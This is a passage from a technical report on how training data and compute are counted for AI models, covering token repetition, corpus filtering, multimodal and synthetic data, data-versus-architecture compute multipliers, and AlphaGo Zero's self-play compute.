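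1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15)) = 3.7.

Forty epochs means 39 repeats, which gives

1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−39/15)) = 14.9.

The first model processes 4 trillion tokens, with little loss from repetition. The second processes 40 trillion. A chart of tokens processed would show ten times as much data for the second model, although the effective amount is only four times as large. The fortieth pass takes as much compute as the first but adds the equivalent of only 77 billion fresh tokens. The effective total cannot exceed 16 trillion tokens, however many passes follow.

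The evidence for the four-epoch result is good. The researchers trained more than 400 models with up to about 9 billion parameters. One of the largest, trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, ended with a loss (prediction error) only 0.5% higher than the same model trained once on 178 billion. The forty-epoch result is much less certain. The formula assumes that extra passes can stop helping but can't make a model worse, whereas some models did get worse partway through training. For models trained for 44 epochs, the formula substantially underestimated the final loss.

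Newer experiments suggest that repeated data loses value sooner. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs and compared them with models that saw only fresh data. Tokens in a second epoch were worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh token. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after

2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 epochs,

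where D is the number of tokens processed and N the number of parameters. The measured values were four to five epochs for up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten epochs for 300. Under the 2023 formula, the average repeated token doesn't lose half its value until about 25 epochs.

Chai and Xiong also found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same data. An effective-token formula can't describe these runs, because it never gives repeated tokens a negative value. A formula that adds a penalty for repetition fitted their results with a typical error of 3% instead of 13%. The penalty grows with the number of extra epochs and shrinks with the amount of unique data per parameter, so a larger model can repeat the same dataset fewer times before its loss starts to rise. In one set of runs, loss was lowest at about 15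 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and at 4 epochs for one with 2 billion.

The order of the data also affects the loss. With the same model size, unique tokens and epochs, replaying each portion of the dataset several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Concentrating the repeats on fewer passages also raised it, though not necessarily by as much. The best value of R* may depend on the type of model too. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) applies the 2023 framework to models that generate text by gradually removing noise, and finds that they make better use of scarce data than models that predict one token after another.

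All these experiments used models far smaller than current frontier systems. A forecaster can reasonably treat data repeated for two to four epochs as almost as useful as fresh data, but any estimate of how much fresh data ten or more epochs are worth is a rough guess.

### Filtering

Most text collected from the web is never used to train a model. For *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) extracted the text of every Common Crawl page from before 2023 and obtained 240 trillion tokens (DCLM-Pool). They kept 3.8 trillion of these, about one token in 63, as a training set called DCLM-Baseline.

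They first used simple rules to remove spam and other unsuitable pages, then removed duplicates with further software. A small classifier scored the remaining pages. Its examples of good text came from a Reddit forum for simple explanations and from OpenHermes-2.5, a set of instructions with answers, according to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). The same paper reports 24 trillion tokens for a version of the corpus that had been cleaned but not yet filtered by the classifier. Roughly one token in ten survived the cleaning, and about one in six of those survived the final selection.

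Other papers report their pipelines' yields in different units. *Dolma* (2024) describes a first stage that cut 175.1 terabytes of web text to 27.7, a yield of about 16%. *Olmo 3* (2025) starts with 252.6 billion documents and has 38.7 billion left, about 15%, after removing unsuitable and non-English pages. These two percentages are not directly comparable, because a rule that mainly removes short pages would discard a much larger share of the documents than of the bytes. Both figures also describe intermediate stages, so neither is comparable with DCLM's overall yield of 1.6%.

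Headline totals almost always refer to the text left after filtering. For DCLM, a chart could use 240 trillion tokens, 24 trillion, 3.8 trillion or the 2.6 trillion that Li and colleagues used to train their main model. The Llama and DeepSeek totals correspond to the last figure. If a developer collects six times as much raw text and keeps one token in 60 instead of one in ten, its reported total doesn't change, although the selection is far stricter and may save a lot of compute.

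Meta also changed its filters between Llama generations. For Llama 1, it used a simple classifier to discard web pages that didn't resemble those cited as references on Wikipedia. For Llama 3, it used Llama 2 to label sample documents by whether they met written quality requirements, then trained a faster model on those labels to score the rest. It also removed lines that appeared more than six times within each group of 30 million documents. The tokens counted for Llama 3 had therefore passed different tests from those counted for Llama 1, and the total doesn't show how much text was removed.

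To build DeepSeek-V4's corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens from web pages alone, filtered as strictly as DCLM's, DeepSeek would have needed about 2,000 trillion raw tokens, more than eight times the size of DCLM-Pool. It therefore probably filtered less strictly or drew heavily on other material. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions code, mathematics, long documents such as scientific papers, and a larger multilingual collection.

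Stricter filtering can make results worse because it leaves less unique text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares an unfiltered pool of 670 million tokens with five filtered subsets of it. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered pool gave better results than all five subsets once training had continued for long enough. A filter that keeps a tenth of such a pool leaves 67 million tokens, so a training run long enough for ten passes over the whole pool would make a hundred passes over the subset. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found filtering by a classifier essential, but they had far more raw text than their models could use. The two results are compatible if the best filter depends on how much compute is available for each raw token. A developer's raw token total, which is seldom published, could therefore become more important as training budgets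 grow.

DCLM's 24-trillion-token corpus still contains many near-duplicates because its builders never compared all the documents with one another, so a model that makes one pass over it trains on some passages many times. A count of "unique tokens" therefore includes every token that a particular duplicate-removal method failed to match. A better method lowers the count without changing what a model can learn from the text.

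### Images, video and model-written text

Llama 3's total of 15.6 trillion tokens covers only text. It leaves out the pictures from Meta's image experiments, in which Meta trained a separate component on pictures and captions and then connected it to the finished language model. Meta pre-trained Llama 4 on text, images and video stills together, and its total includes all three. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* describes the 40 trillion and 22 trillion tokens as multimodal data, including public posts from Instagram and Facebook. Part of the increase from Llama 3 to Llama 4 therefore comes from counting more kinds of data. Meta didn't state in its announcement how large that part is.

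A model reads an image as a series of image tokens, each representing part of the picture. The number of tokens depends on the resolution and on the design of the image component. Ten billion images would add 2.5 trillion tokens at 250 tokens each and 10 trillion at 1,000 tokens each, so a developer could quadruple its count of image tokens without collecting any new pictures. Video makes the problem worse because neighbouring frames are often nearly identical, so they resemble repeated data even if each is technically unique.

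This matters less for compute. An image token that passes through the main model takes about as much arithmetic as a text token, so it belongs in D when estimating the compute used to run that model. The separate image component needs its own estimate.

Token totals count model-written text the same way as human-written text. Nemotron-CC, a web corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens, includes 1.9 trillion that a language model produced by rephrasing existing pages. A count of unique tokens includes all 6.3 trillion as new. The rephrased pages have new wording but mostly old facts, so they are probably worth more than repeated text but less than fresh text. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues has no term for rephrased text. The total also leaves out the compute used to generate it.

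Even a developer may not know how much of its training data was written by models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) states that DeepSeek-V3's base model trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It adds that DeepSeek didn't intentionally include text generated by OpenAI's models in the final phase of pre-training, which leaves open the possibility that the web pages already contained some. For V4, DeepSeek filtered out mass-produced and templated web pages but added "agentic data", which typically records a model using tools to complete tasks. The share of model-written text could therefore have risen or fallen as the token count grew from 14.8 trillion for V3 to 33 trillion for V4.

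Distillation can also change how much a model learns from each token. Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick partly on the predictions of Llama 4 Behemoth, a larger model with 288 billion active parameters. Those predictions carry more information per token than the next token alone, but Maverick's count of 22 trillion tokens would be the same without them.

### Choosing a unit

The right unit depends on the purpose of the forecast. A forecaster estimating compute needs the number of tokens processed, including all repeats and image tokens. Unique bytes and the filtering yield are more useful for judging when developers might run out of text. Effective tokens are the best of these units for predicting performance, but only within one corpus and for a small number of epochs.

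| Unit | What it holds constant | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed | Arithmetic per token, for a given model and passage length | Text per token, repetition, quality |
| Tokens recounted with one reference tokeniser | The rule for splitting text | Language and type of text, repetition, quality |
| Uncompressed bytes of text | Stored text, whatever the tokeniser | Language, repetition, quality, arithmetic per byte |
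| Unique tokens | One count per passage | Number of passes, undetected duplicates, tokeniser |
| Effective tokens (D') | Estimated value relative to a fresh token from the same corpus | Quality of the corpus, tokeniser, effects of model size and data order |
| Raw tokens before filtering | The stage at which counting happens | Share kept, duplicates, tokeniser |
| Separate totals for text, images, video and model-written text | The kind of material | Tokens per image, repetition, quality within each kind |

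## Seven text corpora and seven model designs: how much compute better data is worth

Effective tokens measure how much repeating a corpus is worth, but not how much better one corpus is than another. Researchers express that difference as a compute multiplier, the factor by which a better dataset or method reduces the compute needed for the same performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes an example from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in which a multiplier of 2 lets a developer reach 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. Because Amodei's multiplier is measured in dollars, it also rises when hardware gets cheaper, whereas one measured in FLOP rises only when the model learns more from each operation.

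The most direct public measurement of data's contribution comes from an experiment by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They set out to find how much of pre-training progress from 2019 to 2025 came from better text and how much from better model design.

### The experiment

For each of the seven years, Patel and Han chose one published model recipe and one public corpus. A recipe covers the architecture, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and settings such as the size of each adjustment. The recipes range from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to OLMo-2, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The oldest corpus is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest is UltraFineWeb, whose builders started from scrapes of the whole web and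 trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

Crossing the two lists gives 49 combinations, most of which nobody had tried, such as GPT-2's design with 2025 text. The training budgets ran from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP under the 6ND rule, and every model used the same tokeniser. For each combination, Patel and Han used the compute-optimal size, the number of parameters that gives the best result for the budget. They repeated runs with different random seeds because a model's randomly chosen starting parameters affect its score. The curves of score against compute use at least three seeds, but the full grid of 49 combinations, at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, has only one seed per combination.

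These are very small models. A common rule of thumb from the Chinchilla study is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 10^19 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. Llama 3 405B used 3.8 million times as much compute.

### Why prediction loss is a poor yardstick

Pre-training researchers usually compare models by their loss on text that wasn't in their training data. This works well if all the models were trained on the same corpus, but otherwise the result depends heavily on the test text. A model trained on OpenWebText has an advantage on held-out OpenWebText pages because they resemble its training data. Testing each model on text from its own corpus is no better, since some corpora are easier to predict than others. A model trained and tested on one endlessly repeated sentence would have a loss near zero and no useful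 abilities.

Measuring the loss in bits per byte corrects for different tokenisers, but there is no similar correction for different training text.

Patel and Han therefore used OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple choice. Its scores are noisier, and noise has a large effect on a compute multiplier. For example, if scores rise by 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a one-point error in a score changes the multiplier by a factor of 1.6.

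Another option is to average the loss over several kinds of text. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* does this with three corpora (general web pages, educational pages and model-written text) and finds the same trends on each. Three corpora may still be too few. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measures loss on 585 kinds of text, from a newspaper's website to a Reddit forum on depression, rather than assume that results on one would hold for the others.

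Whether one corpus counts as better than another can also depend on whether it is judged by loss or by benchmarks. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* cites a 2025 study by Saada and colleagues in which filtering with a quality classifier improved benchmark scores but not the loss on high-quality text. That filter's multiplier would be above 1 if measured by benchmarks, but 1 or less if measured by loss.

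The same problem arose in November 2026, when OpenAI proposed loss as a measure for comparing developers' models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) made the case using perplexity, which is the loss on a different scale. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on unseen code from OpenAI. The loss fell about seven times faster after early 2026 than before. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that newer models train more on code, which would lower their loss on code even if they had not improved at anything else.

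Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tested this objection on 19 open models, using web text, code and miscellaneous text that postdates their training data. Losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, which suggests that testing on code does little harm. But the models ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and a much larger model usually predicts every kind of text better. Patel and Han's models all had similar budgets, so the match between training text and test text would matter far more.

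Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out everything that happens after pre-training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), a blog analysis of the OpenAI data, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. In Ivanov's sample, newer models scored higher on an index of many benchmarks than older models with the same loss, and this improvement was about half as fast as that of the best open models. A forecast based on loss alone would miss it.

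### Reading a multiplier off two curves

To calculate a multiplier, researchers plot score against compute for each corpus. They choose a score, find the compute at which each curve reaches it and divide the larger figure by the smaller. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on a newer web corpus, has a simple example with models of 3 billion parameters. The model trained on DCLM's corpus needed 1.227 × 10^21 FLOP to reach an average score of 50.48%. With the FLUX corpus, the same score took 8.044 × 10^20 FLOP. The multiplier is

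1.227 × 10^21 / 8.044 × 10^20 = 1.5.

Patel and Han's main results are for a budget of 10^19 FLOP. The last column of the table converts each gain into the number of months frontier training compute would take to grow by the same factor, assuming it grows fivefold a year.

| What improved | Gain, 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Equivalent growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 12.0× | 1.51× | about 19 months |
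| Model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× | about 10 months |
| Both together | about 15× | 1.57× | about 20 months |

A multiplier of 12 means that a model trained on the 2025 corpus needs about 8.3 × 10^17 FLOP to match one trained on the 2019 corpus with 10^19 FLOP. The gain from data is 3.24 times the gain from model design.

Patel and Han conclude that better recipes and better corpora improve scores mostly independently. A model in which each recipe and each corpus adds a fixed number of points to the score explains 88% of the variance across the grid, so a better recipe generally helped whichever corpus it was paired with. The remaining 12% could still be important, because if most of the variance comes from the corpora, the recipes might explain little more than 12% themselves. With one run per cell, it is hard to separate a real interaction from noise.

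The measured joint gain from better data and model design is 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15. A forecaster who multiplied the separate estimates for data and design would get 12.0 × 3.7 = 44, or 1.88 times a year, and overstate the total threefold. One possible reason for the gap is that better models also gain more from each increase in compute. Suppose the 2025 recipe and corpus together add 7 points at a given amount of compute. If the new model's score changes by 4.25 points for each tenfold change in compute, it can match the old model with 44 times less compute. If the score changes by 6 points, it drops faster as compute is reduced, and the new model can match the old one with only 15 times less.

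### The Pile and the choice of test

Newer corpora didn't always produce better models. Models trained on the Pile, which EleutherAI released at the end of 2020, scored below models trained on the older OpenWebText. The multiplier for switching from OpenWebText to the Pile is therefore less than 1.

This doesn't necessarily make the Pile a worse corpus. It combines web pages with scientific papers, computer code, court opinions and patents, whereas OLMES mostly tests common sense and general knowledge in plain English. A model trained on relatively few tokens sees less ordinary English if many of those tokens are code and patents. Models trained on the Pile would probably have scored highest on a test of programming or biomedical knowledge.

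The choice of test may also have inflated the gain from the newest corpora. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) reports that accuracy on a benchmark rises when researchers select training documents whose wording resembles it. Curators who judge a corpus by its effect on benchmark scores may favour such text without intending to. Part of the twelvefold gain could therefore come from this resemblance, and that part would shrink or disappear on an unrelated test. Giving the same 49 models more tests would be enough to find out. For now, the twelvefold figure applies to easy English questions, and there may be no single multiplier for better data in general.

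### Would the result hold for larger models?

Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less at larger scale. They argue that a small model has little capacity, so poor text crowds out useful material, whereas a large model can absorb almost any text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so developers have to repeat it many times when training a large model. They make the shortage worse by training models on far more tokens than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, was trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter, more than 30 times the Chinchilla ratio.

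There is good evidence that repetition limits the benefit of filtering. *Introspective X Training* (2026) compares models trained on only the best tier of a corpus with models that also saw lower tiers, with the text labeled by quality. The models trained on the best tier alone got worse beyond about 10^21 FLOP, only 100 times Patel and Han's largest budget. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) finds that a looser filter beats repeating the best slice of a small pool, but when repetition was equal, better text consistently gave a lower loss. Higher quality therefore still helps as long as there is enough good text to avoid heavy repetition.

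The evidence on capacity is consistent with Patel and Han's argument. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* compares raw web text with a filtered version that keeps 13% of it. On a pool of 10 billion tokens, a model with 1 billion parameters did better on the raw text after about 10 epochs, but one with 80 million parameters never did. The paper extrapolates that, for all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool, raw text would start to do better near 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run mentioned so far, or nearly five years of growth at five times a year. Even if the extrapolation is right, filtering should still save compute in today's largest runs, though perhaps by much less than a factor of 12.

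The amount of text, by contrast, matters more at larger scales. At the Chinchilla ratio, even the largest budget in the experiment required fewer tokens than OpenWebText contains, so the much greater size of newer corpora hardly mattered. It would matter a lot at the frontier, where Llama 3 405B would have needed more than 1,700 passes over OpenWebText to reach its 15.6 trillion tokens. By the repetition formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, OpenWebText can never be worth more than about 144 billion fresh tokens, however long training continues. No amount of extra compute would make up for the missing text, so the multiplier for a modern corpus over OpenWebText would have no upper limit. Since the value of selecting text probably falls with scale, an experiment at 10^19 FLOP can't show the combined effect of better selection and more text at the frontier.

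The experiment probably also understates the gains from model design. Patel and Han note that much design work makes larger training runs possible by preventing instability or reducing memory use. A run of 10^19 FLOP has few such problems, so solving them adds little to its score.

The 3.7-fold gain from model design leaves out several other improvements. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that two changes could account for most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and the Chinchilla study's correction of the balance between model size and data. Both save more compute in larger runs. Neither contributes to the 3.7, because GPT-2, the starting point, was already a Transformer, and Patel and Han gave every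 recipe its compute-optimal size. The comparison also ends with OLMo-2, which doesn't use a mixture-of-experts design. Byrnes guesses that such designs reduce the compute needed by a factor of two or three. If that saving applied on top of the recipes tested, the total gain from model design would be 7 to 11 times, close to the figure for data.

### Millidge's argument

The experiment resembles one that Beren Millidge proposed in 2025. Millidge is chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). Forecasters usually divide AI progress into growth in compute and a remainder called algorithmic progress. Millidge argued that most of this remainder is progress in data, and that forecasts should treat data as a third term.

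Millidge's main example was Qwen3, a model family that Alibaba released in 2025. By his account, its architecture and training set-up are practically the same as Llama 2's, yet it performs far better, almost entirely because its training data is larger and much closer to the tasks used to test models. The example is suggestive, but Qwen3 also had more text and more compute, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better text. Millidge presented little other evidence. As a cleaner test, he suggested training old and new designs on both old and new data with the same compute, and he expected data to account for most of the gain.

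Patel and Han's results support that prediction for small models, public corpora and easy questions. A rough estimate by Byrnes also gives it some support. Seven years after GPT-2, the small open model Nanochat matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs about 600 times less to train. Byrnes guesses that better data accounts for a factor of 8, better learning algorithms for 5, cheaper hardware for 6 and more efficient use of that hardware for 2.5. Data's lead over algorithms is smaller in these guesses than in the experiment. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also raises the possibility that most software progress comes from data quality.

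This finding and Gundlach and colleagues' explanation of past progress seem to conflict, but both can be true because they define progress differently. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most past progress to two changes in how models are built and sized. They define efficiency by loss, however, and better-chosen text can raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss.

Millidge's claim is also broader than the experiment. His idea of data includes synthetic mathematics and code, worked examples by paid experts, and the simulated websites and software in which models practise tasks during reinforcement learning. He compared the effect to intensive coaching for an exam, which raises the score far more than it raises ability in subjects the exam doesn't cover. Patel and Han tested none of these kinds of data, so their result can't show how much of the recent improvement in frontier models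 comes from data, or whether the gains extend beyond the tasks that developers target.

It is also unclear whether the gain of 1.51 times a year will continue. If it does, it will compound to about 8 times over five more years. Patel and Han point out that curators can improve a fixed stock of web text only so far, so progress could stall unless synthetic data is a good substitute, which they didn't investigate. Progress could also speed up. They cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that past improvements in corpora look like work automated researchers could do by trial and error, training models on different versions of the data and keeping the version that produces the best scores.

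## AlphaGo Zero: counting experience that the learner generates

The text corpora compared so far existed before training began, so the compute figures don't include the work of producing them. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for playing the board game Go, started with no dataset. It learned only from games it played against itself, and playing them took almost all of its training compute.

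### Self-play and tree search

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single neural network that reads a position and produces two outputs: a probability for each possible move, and a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the winner. The network's parameters start out random. Training then repeats five steps:

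1. From the current position, the program looks ahead with 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a path of moves until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined yet, and the network evaluates that position.
2. The program plays a move, favouring those that the simulations tried most often.
3. When the game ends, the program stores each position together with the share of simulations that went to each move and the eventual winner.
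4. Meanwhile, a separate process draws batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games. It adjusts the parameters to bring the network's move probabilities closer to the search's shares, and its prediction closer to the actual result.
5. After every 1,000 adjustments, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the production of games.

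Within a simulation, the search always picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average result the network has predicted after this move, P is the probability the network gave the move, and c is a constant. The search tries promising moves early, but the bonus for a move shrinks with each visit, so the search keeps returning to a move only if its results are good.

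The method works because the search finds better moves than the network does alone. Training on the search results improves the network, which in turn improves later searches. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the fully trained network rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it.

### Compute for playing and compute for learning

Erben and colleagues estimate that generating one move takes about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it takes 10^11, a ratio of 540. This ratio follows almost directly from the algorithm. Choosing a move takes about 1,600 forward passes through the network, while learning from it takes one forward and one backward pass, which together use about as much compute as three forward passes. The expected ratio is therefore 1,600 divided by 3, or about 533.

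These costs match the larger of two runs that Silver and colleagues describe, which lasted 40 days. The main part of its network has 78 layers with about 590,000 parameters each, and it applies every parameter at all 361 points of the board. A forward pass therefore takes

78 × 590,000 × 361 × 2 = 3.3 × 10^10 FLOP,

and 1,600 of them take 5.3 × 10^13.

The 40-day run produced 29 million games. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, an independent cost estimate, assumes an average of 211 moves per game, which implies 6.1 billion moves.

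| Part of the 40-day run | Amount | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 6.1 billion moves | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| Matches between new and old networks | 1.24 million games | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| Parameter updates | 6.3 billion positions | 6.3 × 10^20 |

Counting only the parameter updates would give 6.3 × 10^20 FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the total. Even the matches that tested new networks took 22 times as much compute as the updates. The self-play figure is probably slightly too high, because the larger run stored its evaluations of positions and could reuse them.

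Someone estimating compute from the hardware could make the same mistake. Silver and colleagues say that 64 GPUs updated the parameters but don't say how many machines played the games. For their smaller, three-day run, the independent estimate is that 6,380 of Google's TPU chips played the games.

Epoch AI's older database guide allows contributors to calculate training compute from gradient updates, which would leave out AlphaGo Zero's self-play. But Epoch AI must have counted self-play, since its *Tracking large scale AI models* lists AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master as the first two models above 10^23 FLOP.

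### Games, positions and years of play

AlphaGo Zero's data quantity is harder to state than its training compute. It trained on no human games, so its dataset size is zero in the usual sense, but the experience it generated can be counted in several ways.

| Unit | 3-day run | 40-day run | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter updates | 700,000 | 3.1 million | 4.4× |
| Games | 4.9 million | 29 million | 5.9× |
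| Positions (timesteps) | 1.0 billion | 6.1 billion | 5.9× |
| Positions drawn for training | 1.4 billion | 6.3 billion | 4.4× |
| Positions, with rotations and reflections | 8.3 billion | 49 billion | 5.9× |
| Simulated positions searched | 1.7 trillion | 9.8 trillion | 5.9× |

Epoch AI counts timesteps in reinforcement learning. In AlphaGo Zero a timestep is one move, so the larger run has 6.1 billion. Training also used rotated and mirrored versions of each position as extra examples, since these are equivalent in Go. Including them multiplies the count by eight.

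The number of simulated positions is about 340,000 times the number of games. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, so AlphaGo Zero had a ten-thousandth as much data if we count games, or 33 times as much if we count simulated positions. Neither comparison means much. The program discarded the simulated positions after each search and kept only a summary, so their number measures computation rather than training examples. A game is too coarse a unit for learning which moves to play, since each position has its own search result. It is a more reasonable unit for learning to predict the winner, because all 211 or so positions in a game share one outcome.

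Compute grew about twelvefold between the two runs, but none of the units reflects this growth. The larger run's network was twice as deep, so each simulated position took twice as much compute.

Developers of game-playing systems have also reported experience in years of play. In 2018, OpenAI announced that OpenAI Five, its system for the video game Dota 2, played about 180 years of games against itself every day, or 900 years if each of the five characters it controlled was counted separately. Measuring in years shows how much more the system practiced than any person could, but the result depends on the assumed speed of play. AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games amount to 78 years at the 0.4 seconds it took per move, but about 13,000 years at four hours per game, the basic time allowance in its matches against earlier versions.

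A year of play also contains different amounts of experience in different games. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 30 frames per second, or about 240 million times a year. A year of Go at four hours per game contains about 460,000 moves. But AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 search simulations before each move, which years of play don't reflect. If DeepMind had doubled the number of simulations, the compute would have doubled, but the number of games and the years of play at a human pace would have stayed the same.

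Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the system accumulated thousands of years of human knowledge in a few days. This claim compares what the system learned with the history of Go, so it doesn't measure training data.

How much experience a system needs also depends on the training method. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Eric Jang said that KataGo, an open-source Go program from 2020, cut the compute needed to train a very strong program from scratch 40-fold, though he wasn't certain that it was stronger than AlphaGo Zero. The same saving would cut the total for AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run to about 9 × 10^21 FLOP.

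### The case for counting self-play

Erben and colleagues use AlphaGo Zero to test their proposed rules for which computation developers should count under EU law. The rules include computation that creates training inputs dependent on the model's current state, and exclude computation used to create standard datasets that other developers could reuse. Self-play meets the first condition because the latest accepted network selects every move. Erben and colleagues also argue that the positions would be much less useful for training an entirely different model, because they reflect what AlphaGo Zero's network had learned when it generated them.

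Self-play games are evidently useful to networks that didn't produce them. To compare network designs, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on a fixed set of 2 million games from the end of an earlier AlphaGo Zero run. One of the four had the design of AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Games from the first hours of training, when play was almost random, would have been much less useful to other networks. The reusability of experience therefore depends on how good the player was, and probably rises during training.

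There is a good reason to count self-play in AlphaGo Zero's own compute total, because the program could not have learned without it. But a second developer who trained a new network on the stored games could treat them as a reusable dataset and report only the compute used for parameter updates. The new network might play well with a recorded compute hundreds of times lower than AlphaGo Zero's, because that figure would omit the compute used to generate the games.

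The same asymmetry exists for human data. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professional players' moves better than the self-play version, which nevertheless beat it after less than 24 hours of training. The compute figure for the human-trained network includes no compute for producing the games, because people had played them.

### AlphaGo Zero in the trends of 2018 and 2022

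OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and had risen 300,000-fold by AlphaGo Zero. AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, so the implied figure for AlphaGo Zero is 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is a little under half the total calculated above, which is within the factor of 2 to 3 accuracy that OpenAI aimed for.

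OpenAI must therefore have counted self-play. If it had counted only parameter updates, AlphaGo Zero's compute would have been about 1,300 times AlexNet's and less than a tenth of OpenAI's estimate for Google's 2016 translation system. That system used about 14,000 times AlexNet's compute, so compute also doubled roughly every three and a half months over the four years between them. The steep trend up to 2016 didn't depend on AlphaGo Zero, but its apparent continuation through 2017 depended heavily on counting self-play. The trend up to 2016 is uncertain too, because OpenAI multiplied its hardware estimate for the translation system by about 32 to allow for a larger dataset.

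Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth rate astounding and examined what would follow if it continued. That rate did not continue. Extending the trend from AlphaGo Zero to May 2020 gives about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than 250 times what GPT-3 used. A 2021 analysis, cited in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), found that GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero and concluded that growth had stalled. AlphaGo Zero had therefore made growth look very fast before 2018 and very slow afterwards.

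Sevilla and colleagues compiled data on 123 systems and excluded only low-compute outliers, many of which came from unusual domains such as poker and hide-and-seek. They kept the systems with exceptionally high compute but fitted a separate trend line to them. They chose these systems by eye and then set a statistical threshold to match. Training compute doubled every 9.9 months in the large-scale series and every 5.7 months in the regular one. They found no consistent trend among game-playing systems alone.

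An appendix to the paper fits the line only to models that had set a new compute record, with and without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. The paper's text and table give different results for the fit that includes both models.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2012 to AlphaGo Zero | 3.4 months | 11.5× | 205,000× |
| Record-setting models from 2016 to 2022, both AlphaGo systems included (table) | 8.5 months | 2.7× | 130× |
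| The same models (text) | about 12 months | 2× | 32× |
| Record-setting models from 2016 to 2022, both AlphaGo systems excluded | 7.5 months | 3.0× | 260× |

Excluding the two systems raises the five-year projection by a factor of two or eight, depending on which published figure is right. The trend line then explains 93% of the variation instead of 66%. The number of record-setting models rises from seven to nine, because several later models had been too small to beat the two excluded systems. Sevilla and colleagues caution against fitting trends to record-setters at all, since a few outliers can dominate the result.

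How such an outlier affects the trend depends on its place in the series. AlphaGo Zero made the line steeper in OpenAI's chart, where it came at the end, and flatter in the 2022 series, where it came near the beginning.

Leaving AlphaGo Zero out of a trend meant to describe language models is reasonable because Epoch AI found no game-playing systems above 10^23 FLOP after 2021. However, language models now also learn from attempts they generate themselves. If a series omits self-play in 2017 but counts these attempts in 2026, part of the growth it shows will come from the change in the counting rule.

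## DeepSeek-R1 and its successors: counting reinforcement-learning compute in language models

A language model trained with reinforcement learning generates its own training data, as AlphaGo Zero did. AlphaGo Zero ran a long search before each move, but a language model chooses each token with a single forward pass, so generating an attempt takes less compute than training on it. Leaving generation out of the count would omit a fifth to a quarter of the arithmetic for a language model, and nearly all of it for AlphaGo Zero.

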